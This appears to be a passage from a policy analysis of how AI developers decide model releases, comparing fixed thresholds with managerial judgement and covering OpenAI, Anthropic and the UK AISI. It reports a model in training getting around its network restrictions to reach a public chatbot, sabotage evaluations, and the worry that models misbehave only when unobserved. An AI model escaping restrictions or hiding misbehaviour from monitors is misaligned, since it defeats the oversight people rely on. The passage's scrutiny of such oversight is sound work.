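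The cases support the judgement view. A threshold based on ExploitBench would have lost most of its value once OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into training. Automated graders can also be wrong. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a language model flagged possible sabotage by the models under test, but every flagged case that the researchers checked by hand was a false alarm. A fixed limit on flags could have blocked those models because of the grader's mistakes. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage but warned that a model might misbehave only when confident of not being caught, so a perfect score would not have proved the models safe.

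But the quality of a judgement depends on who makes it, and OpenAI's managers decide on releases in which their company has a commercial interest. The strength of their internal advice is also hard to verify. In August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this. Favourable test results can also lead to broader claims than they support. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, objects to OpenAI calling the model "better aligned" on the basis of simulated tasks, and asks the company to say "better on the evals" if that is what it means.

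Publishing a numerical limit lets outsiders ask whether a developer kept to it, as an OpenAI rule about training shows. In August, OpenAI said that if its monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff would have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they were expected to pause the activity. On 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the response took far longer than the rule allowed.

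A threshold that a company sets for itself also constrains it only weakly if the company can rewrite it before a difficult case arises. Anthropic, for example, had promised to pause under certain conditions, then replaced that promise while it was still developing more capable models, though it did so openly and may have had good reasons.

A developer could reduce the conflict by freezing a rule for each release and letting an expert panel override it in writing. If publishing the tests in advance would make them easier to game, the developer could deposit a hash of the rule with an outside body and reveal the text after the decision. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would get extensive access to OpenAI's models, data and staff, and that public reports would follow. The assessors could use this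 access to check whether OpenAI followed its own rules, but it does not give them a vote on a release.

### What outsiders can infer from a stopped release

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 is consistent with at least three rules: requiring a minimum score on each evaluation, forbidding declines beyond a certain size, or having managers weigh all the results together. The model may also have failed the framework's gate on safeguards, which for a Critical cybersecurity model includes protection against unauthorised actions by the model itself. Jain mentioned a bar but did not say which of these it was.

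OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so OpenAI was not then applying a rule that no safety measure may get worse. It could still have had such a rule for particular measures, or introduced one in the 25 days between that release and the decision on GPT-6.1.

As with research campaigns, many failures may never become public. A model that fails an early internal check may never be named publicly, and a release that went ahead after an override can look the same as one that passed. A register of release reviews would need to record the rule in force on each date and any exception.
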